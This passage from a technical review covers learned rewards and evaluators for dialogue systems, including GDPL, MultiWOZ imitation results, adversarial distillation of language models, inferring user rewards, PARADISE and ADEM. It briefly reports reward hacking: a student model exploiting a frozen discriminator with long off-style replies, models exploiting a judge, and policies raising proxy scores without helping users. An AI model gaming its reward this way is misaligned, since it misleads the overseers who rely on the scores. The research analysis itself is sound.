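where r is the reply's total reward and q is the probability that the current policy would produce it. If two replies have the same reward and the policy produces one of them ten times as often, each copy of the rarer reply counts ten times as much. The weighting corrects for the fact that the policy has not yet caught up with the reward.

Crowd workers preferred this system's replies to those of a purely supervised model in 44% of comparisons and preferred the supervised model's in 27%, with the rest tied. The figures against an earlier adversarial system were 47% and 28%. The workers did not agree closely. They rated 59% of the new system's replies as unusable, compared with 69% of the supervised model's.

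Most of the improvement seems to come from the entropy term rather than from scoring each word. On a scale from 0 to 2, the earlier adversarial system averaged 0.39, slightly below the supervised model's 0.40. When Li and colleagues added only an entropy term to it, its average rose to 0.53. The word-level reward brought this to 0.54. The word-level version won 36% of direct comparisons and lost 27%, so scoring each word may help a little.

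The reward learned here is also rather remote from what a chatbot user wants. Screenwriters wrote the demonstrations to entertain an audience, so a model that learns to imitate them perfectly will sound like a film character. *Limitation Learning* (2025), however, applied adversarial imitation to film conversations to find harmful replies that a dialogue model might produce by accident. For that purpose, it matters less whether the learned reward represents anybody's idea of a good conversation.

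### The challenge from supervised learning

GDPL's results raise the question of whether the policy needed a learned reward or just fuller use of the demonstrations. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke tested this in *Rethinking Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2020), again using MultiWOZ and the rule-based simulator, but with policies that only imitate.

A MultiWOZ policy can choose any combination of 166 basic actions at each turn. The plain supervised policy used one shared output layer for all of them and succeeded in 57.2% of test conversations. The researchers then gave each action its own small output layer, used only to decide whether to include that action. The new network had fewer parameters (133,000 against 184,000) and succeeded in 86.3% of conversations, compared with 81.7% for GDPL in their runs.

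They also built an adversarial method that needs neither a simulator nor reinforcement learning. The policy chooses actions in states taken from the human conversations, and a reward model learns to score the operators' actions higher than the policy's. Choosing an action is an all-or-nothing step, so the policy could normally learn from this score only by trial and error. The researchers used an approximation called Gumbel-Softmax to make the choice smooth, which let them calculate directly how a small change in the policy would change its score. This method started from the better supervised policy and reached 87.4%.

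They repeated the experiment with smaller shares of the human conversations. The figures are success rates:

| Method | 10% of data | 40% | 70% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, shared output layer | 31.7% | 59.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% |
| GDPL, same kind of network | 21.2% | 68.0% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| Supervised, separate output layers | 27.0% | 79.4% | 85.1% | 86.3% |
| The same plus simulator-free adversarial training | 37.2% | 81.6% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
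| Supervised, choosing actions one after another | 70.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 81.6% |

With only a tenth of the data, GDPL did worse than the supervised policy of the same design. A reward model trained on few operators' conversations is a poor guide to what operators would do, and the policy then learns from the model's errors. The supervised policy in the last row, which picks its actions in sequence so that each can depend on the earlier ones, did far better than any other on the smallest set. A company with few logged conversations would apparently gain more from a suitable network than from a learned reward.

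Li and colleagues concluded that adversarial systems get most of their performance from the supervised stage. When they varied the amount of supervised training beforehand, adversarial training added little, and it could make GDPL worse if the starting policy was weak. This conclusion fits their simulator-free method, which added only 1.1 points to its starting policy on the full data. It fits GDPL less well, because GDPL scored 24.5 points more on the full data than the supervised policy with the same kind of network. A hand-written reward on such a network achieved 57.4%, practically no gain. So the learned reward helped, but a better output layer helped slightly more and required far fewer resources. Testing GDPL with the better output layer would settle the matter. Without that test, one can't tell whether the learned reward does more than make up for what the shared output layer failed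 to learn from the demonstrations.

Their user-experience test complicates the ranking. Crowd workers read pairs of simulated conversations and chose the system that they thought gave the better experience:

| Compared with GDPL | Preferred | GDPL preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, separate output layers | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| The same plus simulator-free adversarial training | 39 | 51 | 10 |
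| Supervised, choosing actions one after another | 50 | 44 | 6 |

The two systems with higher success rates than GDPL thus did worse with readers. Li and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary information in their replies. The success check requires a system to supply everything the user requested but does not penalise extra information, so a system can raise its success rate by giving a hotel's full details. However, with 100 pairs in each row, none of these margins is large enough to rule out chance. The test is a reason to distrust small differences in success rate, but it does not show that GDPL is better.

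### Adversarial rewards for language models

Language models made the supervised approach the usual starting point. Developers first fine-tune a model to reproduce example responses, the same kind of imitation as in the MultiWOZ experiments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward is not given but has to come from data. The paper also counts training on people's preferences between responses as IRL, although those data are judgements rather than demonstrations.

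Their survey explains what an adversarial reward can add to imitation. Suppose a policy makes the wrong choice 1% of the time in situations from the log. A mistake can take it into a situation that no operator faced, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes over T steps grows with 0.01 × T². If the policy could learn the right action in the situations it reaches itself, the number would grow only with 0.01 × T. Over ten turns, leaving aside a constant, that would mean 0.1 mistakes instead of one. The log doesn't contain the right actions for those situations, but a reward model can at least score what the policy did in them.

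The two approaches also make different compromises when the policy cannot copy the demonstrator exactly. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the policy, which heavily penalises the policy for missing anything the demonstrator might say. Some adversarial methods minimise the divergence in the other direction, which penalises the policy for saying things the demonstrator would not. Suppose some operators handle complaints with a long apology and others with a quick refund. A small model trained with the first objective will spread its probability over both responses and may blend them badly, while one trained with the second can produce only the response it does well. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes another formulation, which keeps the supervised objective but requires the policy to be optimal for some reward. The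 policy can then depart from the demonstrations while still serving the aim they imply.

The largest tests with chatbot prompts use another language model as the demonstrator. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected responses from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of people's conversations with chatbots. Their discriminator, a copy of the student model with an added output for a score, learns to score the teacher's response above the student's. The student writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes those that score above their average more likely.

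A GPT-4o judge scored the replies, with 50 meaning parity with GPT-4o's own reference answers. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 52.1 after adversarial training, while the teacher scored 51.7. The differences are small, and the adversarial students also wrote longer replies, which may have raised their scores. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens after adversarial training, against 319 after fine-tuning. In human comparisons, however, the adversarial students won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost every pairing, so the judge's biases are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

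Ye and colleagues also tried training a discriminator once and then freezing it. After about 300 training steps, the student got high scores with responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were far from the teacher's style. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved a result that helps to explain this. For a given prompt x, the ideal discriminator's score for a response y is

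r(x,y) = log(τ(y|x) / q(y|x)) + c(x)

where τ is now the teacher's probability of giving that response, q is the probability under the student responses used for comparison, and c is the same for all responses to the prompt. Suppose the teacher confirms a booking 80% of the time and the student 20%. Confirming then scores 2.77 points more than not confirming. Once the student also confirms 80% of the time, the difference is zero, although confirming is as good an idea as it was before. If the student goes on to 95%, confirming scores 1.56 points less.

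The score therefore measures how the student differs from the teacher at that moment, not how good a response is. A frozen discriminator keeps scoring responses by old differences after the student has eliminated them. GDPL's per-turn reward, f − log π, has a similar form. If f has learned the logarithm of the operators' probabilities, this reward is the same ratio. In that case, f alone would still be meaningful after training, unlike an ordinary discriminator's score.

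Constant updating also has a drawback, because the discriminator can lose its ability to detect faults that the student has recently stopped showing. Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training, which raised average judge scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over the original method. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) recalibrated the rewards within each group of responses, and the score of a student with 3 billion parameters rose from 56.4 to 60.5, as measured by a different judge. All these studies train on single responses to prompts, so they do not test whether a learned reward helps a system plan over several turns, as GDPL was meant to. A student that learns from GPT-5-Chat also learns its mistakes about users.

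Other recent work uses demonstrations from people, but much of it concerns reasoning problems. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes several such methods, including one in which a single model both generates answers and distinguishes them from the experts' answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) also derives the reward from a classifier that separates demonstrations from the policy's responses. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a discriminator on human answers and counts its score only if the response passes an automatic check. A hotel company could similarly reward an operator-like manner only in conversations that end in a valid booking, although it would then need to know what the traveller wanted.

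The simpler method has again worked well for human conversation. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained language models to predict what a person would say next. When a language-model judge supplied the reward, the models learned to exploit the judge and did not become more like people. Training them directly to give the real replies a higher probability improved their predictions.

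## Inferring users' own rewards from their actions

A hotel company can also apply IRL to the traveller's side of the log. If a traveller turns down a three-star hotel and asks about four-star prices, the company can use IRL to look for a reward that would explain those choices. The user is then the decision-maker and the system is the environment. The state includes what the system has just said, the action is the user's next message, and the transition probabilities describe how the system tends to reply.

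A system trained on a reward inferred from operators' conversations usually behaves much like the operators. Travellers' behaviour doesn't demonstrate how to run a booking service. A reward inferred from it indicates only which replies travellers value, and the developer can look for better ways of producing those replies. Dialogue researchers first used such rewards for the more modest purpose of building simulated users.

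### Simulated users with their own goals

Most simulators built from data reproduced the statistics of recorded conversations, such as how often users confirm a detail when asked. These statistics are little help when a policy in training does something the recorded system never did. *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning* (Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues, 2011) proposed inferring the users' reward and choosing the simulator's actions to maximise it. If that reward favours getting parking and keeping conversations short, a simulated traveller has a reason to mention parking when a new policy doesn't ask about it.

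Learning a single reward for all users would produce an average user who may resemble nobody. *Clustering Behaviors Of Spoken Dialogue Systems Users* (Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues, 2012) therefore sorts conversations by type of user. It describes each conversation by its discounted feature totals, which Abbeel and Ng had averaged to get feature expectations. If users with the same reward behave alike, their totals should lie close together, so a standard clustering algorithm can group the conversations even though the rewards are unknown.

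The researchers first tried this on 3,000 restaurant enquiries from two hand-written simulated users. One usually gave all the details as soon as the system greeted it, and the other usually waited for questions. The first user had 1,544 of the conversations and the second had 1,456. The program found groups of 1,549 and 1,451 with matching patterns of behaviour.

They then applied the method to 480 conversations between people and a restaurant system and settled on four groups. The average similarity of a conversation to its group's centre was between 0.55 and 0.70, where 1 means identical in direction, compared with 0.4 for the undivided set. This is weak evidence for four kinds of user, because dividing almost any varied collection makes the parts more uniform. The method also groups conversations rather than people, so if the speech recogniser keeps mishearing a patient user, that conversation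 may be grouped with those of users who like to repeat themselves.

*Behavior Specific User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* combines the two ideas, using IRL to simulate the different behaviours found in one set of conversations. Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with real customers and showed that unrepresentative simulated users are still a problem with language models.

### What a museum log can reveal

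Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, wanted to infer users' reward to measure how well a system serves different people. They used five months of logs from an archaeological museum, where visitors explored eight topics, each with three objects, on interactive displays. After removing sessions with no interactions or no recorded age, they had 3,559 sessions by adults and 1,135 by children. They used maximum-entropy IRL to infer a separate reward for each group, with features for the topic, the object's position and the time spent on it.

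Food had the highest weight for both adults and children. Architecture had a weight of −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children, while death had a weight of 0.13 for adults and 0.65 for children. Li and colleagues suggest that children are more curious than adults about frightening things.

The weights don't really support this. Every state has exactly one topic, so adding the same number to all eight topic weights gives every session of the same length the same bonus and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Only the differences between topics within a group are therefore informative, and the children's weights are higher for almost every topic. Death ranks seventh out of eight for adults and sixth for children. The contrast is more convincing for the army, which ranks fourth for adults and seventh for children. Nobody asked the visitors what they had enjoyed, and a display near the entrance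 could have attracted more of them whatever its topic.

### Changing the system to suit the inferred reward

Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems*, went on to use the inferred reward to improve the system itself. Li (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-driven Objectives*, describes an extended version. The method, Interactive System Optimizer (ISO), measures a system's quality by how much reward a user can get from it. If T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the system responds with s′ when the user takes action a in state s, the quality is

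V*(T) = max over user policies π of E[r(s₁) + γr(s₂) + γ²r(s₃) + …]

and the aim is to find the T with the highest V*(T). ISO repeats five steps:

1. Collect a log of users' sessions with the current system.
2. Infer the users' reward r from their actions.
3. Calculate the best user policy for this reward and the current system.
4. Swap the roles. The system now chooses the next response, and the policy from step 3 plays the user. Use reinforcement learning to find the responses that bring this user the most reward.
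5. Release the new system, let users adapt to it and return to step 1.

Suppose travellers whose search fails usually ask about nearby dates and then look through the results. Step 2 would give a high reward to seeing alternative dates, and step 4 would teach the system to offer them straight after a failed search.

The developer has to limit what the system can do in step 4. Otherwise the system would jump to the most rewarding state, such as a confirmed booking, before identifying which hotel the traveller wanted.

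Li assumes that users act, with some noise, to maximise their reward, that they all want roughly the same things, and that they keep using a system only if they get some value from it. The system must be of some use from the start, and it should change gradually so that users can adapt.

### Tests with simulated users

In the first experiment, a system had 64 possible states and the user had four actions. A random quarter of the states were worth 1 point and the rest nothing. After each action, the system could move to any of 2, 8 or 32 states. Li generated 40 such systems and ran 90 to 120 rounds of optimisation, collecting 15,000 sessions in each round. Some simulated users always acted in their own best interest. In other tests, 60% of the sessions came from users who picked the action an optimal user would be least likely to take.

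The table gives the average V*, calculated with the true reward. For the last column, the program also received an exact score for every session, which let it recover the true reward.

| Possible next states | Before | After, optimal users | After, 60% contrary sessions | After, true reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.86 | 3.71 | 4.08 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.04 | 3.41 | 4.21 |
| 32 | 1.50 | 2.45 | 1.92 | 4.21 |

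The smallest improvement was 27%, from 2.92 to 3.71. Li lists it as 127%, which is the final value as a percentage of the initial one. With optimal users and eight possible next states, the value roughly doubled, and ISO achieved 92% of the gain possible with the true reward. With 32 possible next states, it achieved only 35%. As the system improved, users' sessions increasingly passed through the same states, so the log contained less and less information about the others. A company that repeatedly tunes its system could have the same problem.

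Surprisingly, ISO still improved the systems when most sessions worked against the user's interests. Part of the reason may be that optimisation makes a system more predictable, which helps users even if the inferred reward is wrong. Suppose a user has two buttons, each equally likely to give a good or a bad result, so the user gets a good result half the time. If a developer who knows nothing about the user's tastes fixes each button's result by tossing a coin, there is a 75% chance that at least one button will always be good, and a user who adapts will press that one. A comparison with systems optimised for a random reward would show how much of the improvement came from learning what users wanted. Without that comparison, the gains can't all count as evidence that IRL found the right reward.

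The second experiment used neural networks for the user, the system and the reward. States consisted of 50 numbers, and the user had ten actions. Li inferred the reward from 20,000 sessions with adversarial IRL and penalised the new system for departing too far from the old one. When the true reward was the average of the squares of the 50 numbers, the average return across five initial systems rose over three rounds. It also rose when the program used its own reconstruction of the user in step 4, so a company would need real users only for the logs. When the true reward was a randomly initialised network, the gains were smaller and some systems got worse after the first round. Li argues that real preferences are less arbitrary than a random network, though they are probably also more complicated than an average of squares.

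Li acknowledges that the method needs many good sessions, that real users differ in what they want, and that a simulation may be far from a real application. Step 4 is also difficult in conversation, because the system has to choose among all possible next states. These include every reply it could give, and a language model can give practically any reply. The experiments also could not test whether continued use means satisfaction, because all simulated sessions in the first experiment lasted 30 to 40 steps, and those in the second had no stated option of leaving in frustration.

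### When persistence is a sign of failure

Suppose a traveller asks whether a booking can be cancelled for free, and the system replies with the check-in times. The traveller rephrases the question three times and gets a similar reply each time. The system is failing the traveller, but anyone who assumes that people continue when they get value from a system would see a persistent, interested user.

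The error arises because IRL evaluates the traveller's choices using the system's actual behaviour, which the traveller can only guess. Suppose an answer is worth 10 points to the traveller, each further message subtracts 1 point, and the traveller thinks a new wording has a 30% chance of working. Rephrasing then seems worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 points, which is better than leaving with nothing. But if the system has no information about cancellations, the real chance is zero. A traveller who knew this would leave, so IRL has to attribute the extra message to a reward for something else in the exchange.

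If three quarters of travellers rephrase once and a quarter leave, and the model treats this as a single choice, maximum-entropy IRL assigns another irrelevant reply a reward of ln 3 (about 1.1 points) relative to leaving. The true value is −1. A system optimised for the inferred reward would learn to give replies that prompt travellers to try again.

If rephrasing really did work 30% of the time, IRL could attribute it to the value of the answer. The inference is therefore least reliable for questions the system can never answer, which are the ones the company most needs to find. Adding a feature for repeated questions would not be enough, because the model could fit the behaviour by assigning a reward to repetition itself. The model would have to represent what travellers believe about the system, or the developer would need other evidence that the question went unanswered.

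The options shown also limit what a choice can reveal. If the system shows only three-star and five-star hotels, a traveller who wants four stars may book the three-star one. The log records a choice of three stars over five but nothing about four, so it gives an optimiser no evidence for adding four-star hotels.

Users also adapt to a system's faults. A traveller who has learned that full sentences confuse the system may type "hotel Paris parking", and IRL may infer a preference for short commands. ISO collects a new log after each change, which could correct this error, but it assumes that users eventually find the best way to use the new version. Many will keep typing keywords out of habit after the system has learned to understand sentences, and those who gave up on the old version won't appear in the new log. *Co-adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* proposes training the system and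 a simulated user together so that each keeps adjusting to the other, but a simulated user that always optimises its behaviour doesn't reproduce real users' habits.

Habit may already have affected the museum results. The first object in each display had a weight of 0.94 for children, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the other two. A child who touches whatever comes first and then leaves produces the same record as one who prefers that object. The museum could distinguish the two by shuffling the objects at random and checking whether children still favour the same object or whichever one comes first. A hotel company could show four-star hotels to a random selection of travellers and see who books them. For the cancellation question, it could give some travellers a correct answer and check whether they still rephrase.

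## Evaluators trained on ratings of conversations

A company that asks travellers to rate their conversations has less need to guess whether a repeated question showed interest or frustration. An evaluator trained on the ratings can score the many conversations that nobody rated. What the evaluator learns depends on who gave the ratings. Travellers know what kind of hotel they wanted, but may not notice that the system has booked the wrong dates. Researchers more often pay people to carry out an assigned task and rate the result, and these participants can forget part of the task or answer carelessly. In other studies, paid readers rate conversations they took no part in, so they have to guess what the user wanted.

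### PARADISE

Probably the earliest evaluator of this kind comes from *PARADISE* by Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997). It predicts users' satisfaction from how well the task went and how much effort it took:

Performance = αN(κ) − w₁N(c₁) − w₂N(c₂) − …

Here κ measures task success, each c is a cost such as the number of turns, and α and the w's are weights. N expresses each quantity as a number of standard deviations above or below its average, which puts seconds, turns and success on the same scale.

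Task success is corrected for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details, such as the departure city, that match the user's instructions at the end of the conversation. P(E) is the share that would match by chance. If 80% match and 50% would match by chance, κ is 0.6. The researchers find the weights by surveying users about their satisfaction and running a linear regression, which picks the weights that best predict the answers.

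Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for 16 users of two train-timetable systems. Satisfaction ran from 1 to 6, and the regression gave

Performance = 0.40N(κ) − 0.78N(repairs)

where repairs are utterances spent on correcting misunderstandings. The total number of utterances dropped out because it rose and fell almost exactly with the number of repairs.

One user of system A got every detail right (κ = 1) after 10 repairs. Over all 16 users, κ averages 0.747 with a standard deviation of 0.348, and repairs average 18.5 with a standard deviation of 12.3. This user's κ is therefore 0.73 standard deviations above average and their number of repairs is 0.69 below, so their predicted performance is 0.40 × 0.73 + 0.78 × 0.69 = 0.83. A user of system B who also got every detail right, with almost no repairs, has a predicted performance of 1.43. The first user gave a satisfaction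 rating of 4, and the second gave a 6.

System B has higher average performance than system A (0.44 against −0.44), although its users completed less of the task. They needed about 10 repairs on average, compared with 27 for system A. Under the fitted weights, raising κ from 0.19 to 1 improves performance about as much as avoiding 15 repairs.

Once developers have the weights, they can score new conversations without a survey. *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012) reports that researchers used PARADISE scores as a reward for training policies in 1998 and 2011. The researchers still needed to know whether the task had succeeded, as they would with a hand-written reward.

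### What the formula leaves out

Larsen (2003), in *On the Usability of Spoken Dialogue Systems*, applied PARADISE to a Danish telephone banking service. The analysis covered 35 users who had run into problems and needed an extra call to finish their two assigned tasks. Task success and speech-recognition accuracy were the only significant predictors of satisfaction, with weights of 0.41 and 0.47. Together they explained 51% of the variation in users' answers, similar to the 38% to 55% found for systems at AT&T. The 51% is probably too high, because Larsen tried several groups of survey questions, kept the one that gave the best fit, and measured the fit on the same 35 users.

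Larsen objected that there was no hard evidence for a straight-line relationship between such measures and satisfaction. Studies of speech recognition had seldom found a straight line, and some had found a threshold at which the slope changed abruptly. Suppose travellers don't mind a conversation of up to eight turns but quickly lose patience after that. A straight line would treat every turn as equally annoying, so a policy trained on it would drop a useful question from a five-turn conversation even though nobody minded the extra turn.

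The regression identifies features that correlate with satisfaction, but a policy trained to maximise the predicted score can improve those features without making users more satisfied. For example, recognition accuracy has a positive weight because users are happier when the system understands them. A policy could raise accuracy by asking only yes-or-no questions, since short answers are easier to recognise, but travellers might find that tedious.

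The ratings are another weakness. In the whole banking trial, 96% of users reported that they completed both tasks, but only 74% had. If satisfaction depends on what users believe they achieved, an evaluator will learn the same mistake. Larsen also suspected that people in such trials answer differently from real customers because they have no use for the information they obtain. In *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability* (2003), Larsen pointed out that researchers rarely validate their satisfaction surveys, including the one used for PARADISE.

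### Inferring a reward from scored conversations

PARADISE gives a score to a whole conversation. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin wanted to divide such a score among the steps, so that a policy could learn from each one. Their method is halfway between IRL and evaluation. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, as Abbeel and Ng did, but it fits the weights to ratings and does not assume that the recorded conversations were good. If μ(h) stands for the discounted feature totals of a conversation h, and v for its score, the program looks for the weights w that minimise

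Σ (vᵢ − w · μ(hᵢ))²

Suppose travellers rate three hotel conversations from 0 to 10. A booking in four turns gets 9, a booking in ten turns gets 6, and a failure in four turns gets 3. Without discounting, the two bookings differ by six turns and 3 points, so each turn lowers the rating by half a point. The two four-turn conversations differ only in the booking, so the booking adds 6 points. With a starting value of 5, the totals match all three ratings. Unlike the first round of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in the earlier example, the regression gives length a negative weight, because the slow booking got a lower rating.

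El Asri and colleagues tested the method on 740 calls to a system that arranged visits by telephone technicians, using 540 calls for training and 200 for testing. The callers had rated the calls on a scale from −1 to 1. The inferred rewards summed to totals that differed from the callers' ratings by 0.29 on average. A second method, which first estimated how promising each state was and then rewarded moves to better states, had an average error of 0.31. Both errors are large for a scale with a range of 2.

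When the researchers replaced the callers' ratings with a score calculated from dialogue features that also defined the states, the errors fell to 0.07 and 0.03. Much of the difficulty with real ratings therefore seems to come from information the system did not record. Some callers accepted a different appointment from the one they were supposed to make, and gave poor ratings. The system put these calls in the same final state as correct appointments, so the inferred reward was too high for the wrong appointments and too low for the right ones. In addition, one step in the dialogue always followed another, so even with more ratings the researchers could not have determined which of the two deserved the credit.

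### Do scores make good demonstrations unnecessary?

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many scored conversations the regression needs. They assumed that each score equals the conversation's true return plus a random error that averages zero. With d features and n conversations, the squared error of the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. The loss from following the inferred reward shrinks at the same rate, but is multiplied by a factor that grows when the new policy reaches states that are rare in the recorded conversations. Those conversations can be bad, as long as they resemble the ones the new policy will have.

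The assumption about errors is also stronger than it looks. The effects of travellers' good and bad moods cancel out over many ratings. But if most travellers fail to notice a wrong booking, their errors are all in the same direction, and collecting more ratings will not correct them.

To find out when scores are worth collecting, the researchers generated random decision problems with 100 states and gave the recorded sequences of actions artificial, noisy scores. They then varied the quality of the demonstrator. With 300 sequences, a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which ignores the scores, matched the score-based method only if the demonstrator acted optimally in about 60% of the states. With 500 sequences, the demonstrator had to act optimally in about 80%. For a newer IRL algorithm, the thresholds were 40% with 300 sequences and 55% with 500. A hotel company with excellent operators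 might therefore not need ratings, but one with a large log from a mediocre system would benefit from them.

The researchers also trained a policy for a system that negotiates appointments. Users had rated 1,734 conversations with a real system from 1 to 10. The researchers used these ratings to build a predictor of users' ratings from the number of turns, the speech recogniser's rejections and average confidence, and task completion. The predictor then scored simulated conversations, and the program inferred a reward from those scores. The table compares a hand-written policy with one trained on a reward inferred from 1,500 simulated conversations.

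| Policy | Predicted rating | Turns | Recogniser rejections | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Trained on the inferred reward | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Task completion here measures how well the agreed time suited the two sides, with the user's preference counting twice as much as the system's. Under the new policy, the predicted rating rose by 0.18 points while the appointments got worse. El Asri and colleagues describe this as a better compromise, since long conversations are known to annoy users. They may be right, but no users tried the new policy, and the predicted gain comes from the same predictor that supplied the training scores. Users might prefer a more convenient appointment even if it took two more turns.

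### Using only the order of the ratings

A strict rater may give a conversation 3 points where a lenient one gives 6, even if they agree on which of two conversations is better. *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012) therefore uses only the order of the ratings. The program searches for a reward function that gives the better-rated conversation in each pair the higher total reward. When it gets a pair in the wrong order, it raises the rewards for the steps in the better-rated conversation and lowers them for the steps in the other.

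The data were 1,260 conversations in which one person tried to be a good listener to another. Two outside raters read the conversations and judged, on a seven-point scale, whether they would have felt listened to in the speaker's place. The ratings did not include the speakers' own opinions.

The researchers trained on one rater's scores and tested on the other's. The learned reward's ranking of the test conversations had a correlation of 0.20 with the second rater's. The correlation was 0.07 for a method that used the ratings directly as rewards, and zero for maximum-entropy IRL, which learned only from well-rated conversations. The two raters' correlation with each other was only 0.21, so the learned reward agreed with the second rater almost as well as the first rater did, but that is a very low standard. The conversations were all between people and few went badly wrong, so the raters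 had only small differences to judge.

In another test, Sugiyama and colleagues used only the conversations on which the two ratings were at most one point apart. The correlation rose to 0.36 for the program and 0.82 for the raters. This selection guarantees the raters a high correlation, but the program evidently missed much of what they agreed on. It had only labels such as "greeting" or "question", while the raters could see what people had said. Sugiyama and colleagues tested the reward only on recorded conversations and left tests with live users for later.

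### Asking for a rating only when it is needed

All these methods need ratings before training starts. Su and colleagues instead collected ratings while a telephone system for restaurant information was learning its policy. After each conversation, the program predicted whether the user would call it a success, and asked the user only if the prediction was uncertain.

Conversations vary in length, so the program first converts each one to a summary of fixed size. It describes each turn with 74 numbers, which cover the user's likely intention, the restaurant details mentioned so far, the system's action and the turn's position in the conversation. A neural network processes the turns in both directions and condenses them into 64 numbers. The researchers trained it together with a second network to reconstruct the turns from those 64 numbers, using 8,565 recorded conversations and no ratings.

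A Gaussian process then predicts success from the summary. It relies on the idea that similar conversations tend to get similar ratings, and measures the similarity of two summaries d and d′ by

k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

The first term falls as the summaries move apart, at a rate set by l, and p sets its overall size. The σₙ² term allows for noise, so that one careless rating does not change the predictions for all similar conversations. For a new conversation, the process produces an estimate μ and a variance σ², which is large if the program has few similar ratings. The probability of success is

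P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose μ is 1.5. If the program already has many ratings of similar conversations and σ² is 0.25, the probability is 91%. If it has few and σ² is 3, the probability is 77%. After an initial period with more frequent questions, the program asked for a rating whenever the probability was between 15% and 85%, so it would ask only in the case with few similar ratings. The policy's reward for success then depended on the user's answer if there was one, and otherwise on the prediction.

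The users were paid crowd workers who were assigned tasks and held the conversations themselves. Over three training runs of 850 conversations each, the program requested 454 ratings, about 150 per run, or 18% of the conversations. The table shows, for two stages of training, how often users said they had found all the information they were looking for.

| What decided whether a conversation counted as a success | Conversations 400–500 | Conversations 500–850 |
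|---|---|---|
| User's rating, discarding conversations where the task check disagreed | 85.0% | – |
| Network trained on 1,000 simulated conversations | 89.0% | – |
| User's rating every time | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process with occasional questions | 91.7% | 90.9% |

In the first stage, chance could explain the differences between the last three rows. The system that discarded conversations needed about 700 to obtain 500 usable ones. In the later stage, the Gaussian process was significantly better than a system that had a rating for every conversation. Su and colleagues presumed that it did better because it allows for noise, as workers forgot parts of their task and gave inconsistent answers. This explanation is plausible, but the percentages in the table come from the same kind of workers. An independent check of what the workers had been told would make the result more convincing.

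The program was much better at recognising success than failure. Users rated 204 of the 2,096 conversations without a question as failures, and the program detected only 52% of these. Its overall accuracy was 95%, but it would have reached 90% by predicting success every time. The policy received the full reward for success in nearly 100 failed conversations. The method is also least able to correct these errors, because the program asks no questions when it is confident. A company could reduce the problem by also requesting ratings for a small random sample of the confident predictions.

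### Rating a single response

A rating of a whole conversation does not show which replies were good. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) introduced ADEM, an evaluator for individual responses. For its training data, paid crowd workers read 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations and rated each from 1 to 5. Three programs produced some of the replies, and other crowd workers wrote the rest.

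Researchers had usually scored such replies by counting the words they shared with a reference answer, meaning the reply that someone had actually posted. This works badly for conversation. If a traveller asks about parking and the reference says "yes, there's a garage", the reply "you can leave your car downstairs" shares no words with it. ADEM also uses the reference, but compares meanings and takes the preceding conversation into account. A neural network converts the context, the reference and the response to be scored into lists of numbers c, r and r̂, and the score is

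score = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β

The part with M measures how well the response fits the context, and the part with N measures how well it matches the reference. The constants α and β put the scores between 1 and 5 before training begins. Training adjusts the matrices M and N to reduce the squared difference between the score and the reader's rating. The researchers had already trained the network to predict the next message in a conversation, so they needed ratings only to train M and N.

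ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the readers' ratings on 616 replies from conversations not used in training, compared with 0.15 for the best word-counting measure. ADEM's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. No evaluator could account for all of it, because only one reader rated each reply and readers differ.

When Lowe and colleagues averaged the scores for each source of replies, the correlation was 0.95. There were only four sources, including people, but averaging does cancel out many errors. ADEM may therefore be able to rank systems of very different quality but not to choose between two replies, which re-ranking requires. In one of their examples, someone asks whether the oysters were worth the wait. The reply "they were!" got 5 from the reader and 3.1 from ADEM. A vague reply about not being sure what to do got 3 from the reader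 and 3.4 from ADEM, so a re-ranker using ADEM would have chosen the vague one.

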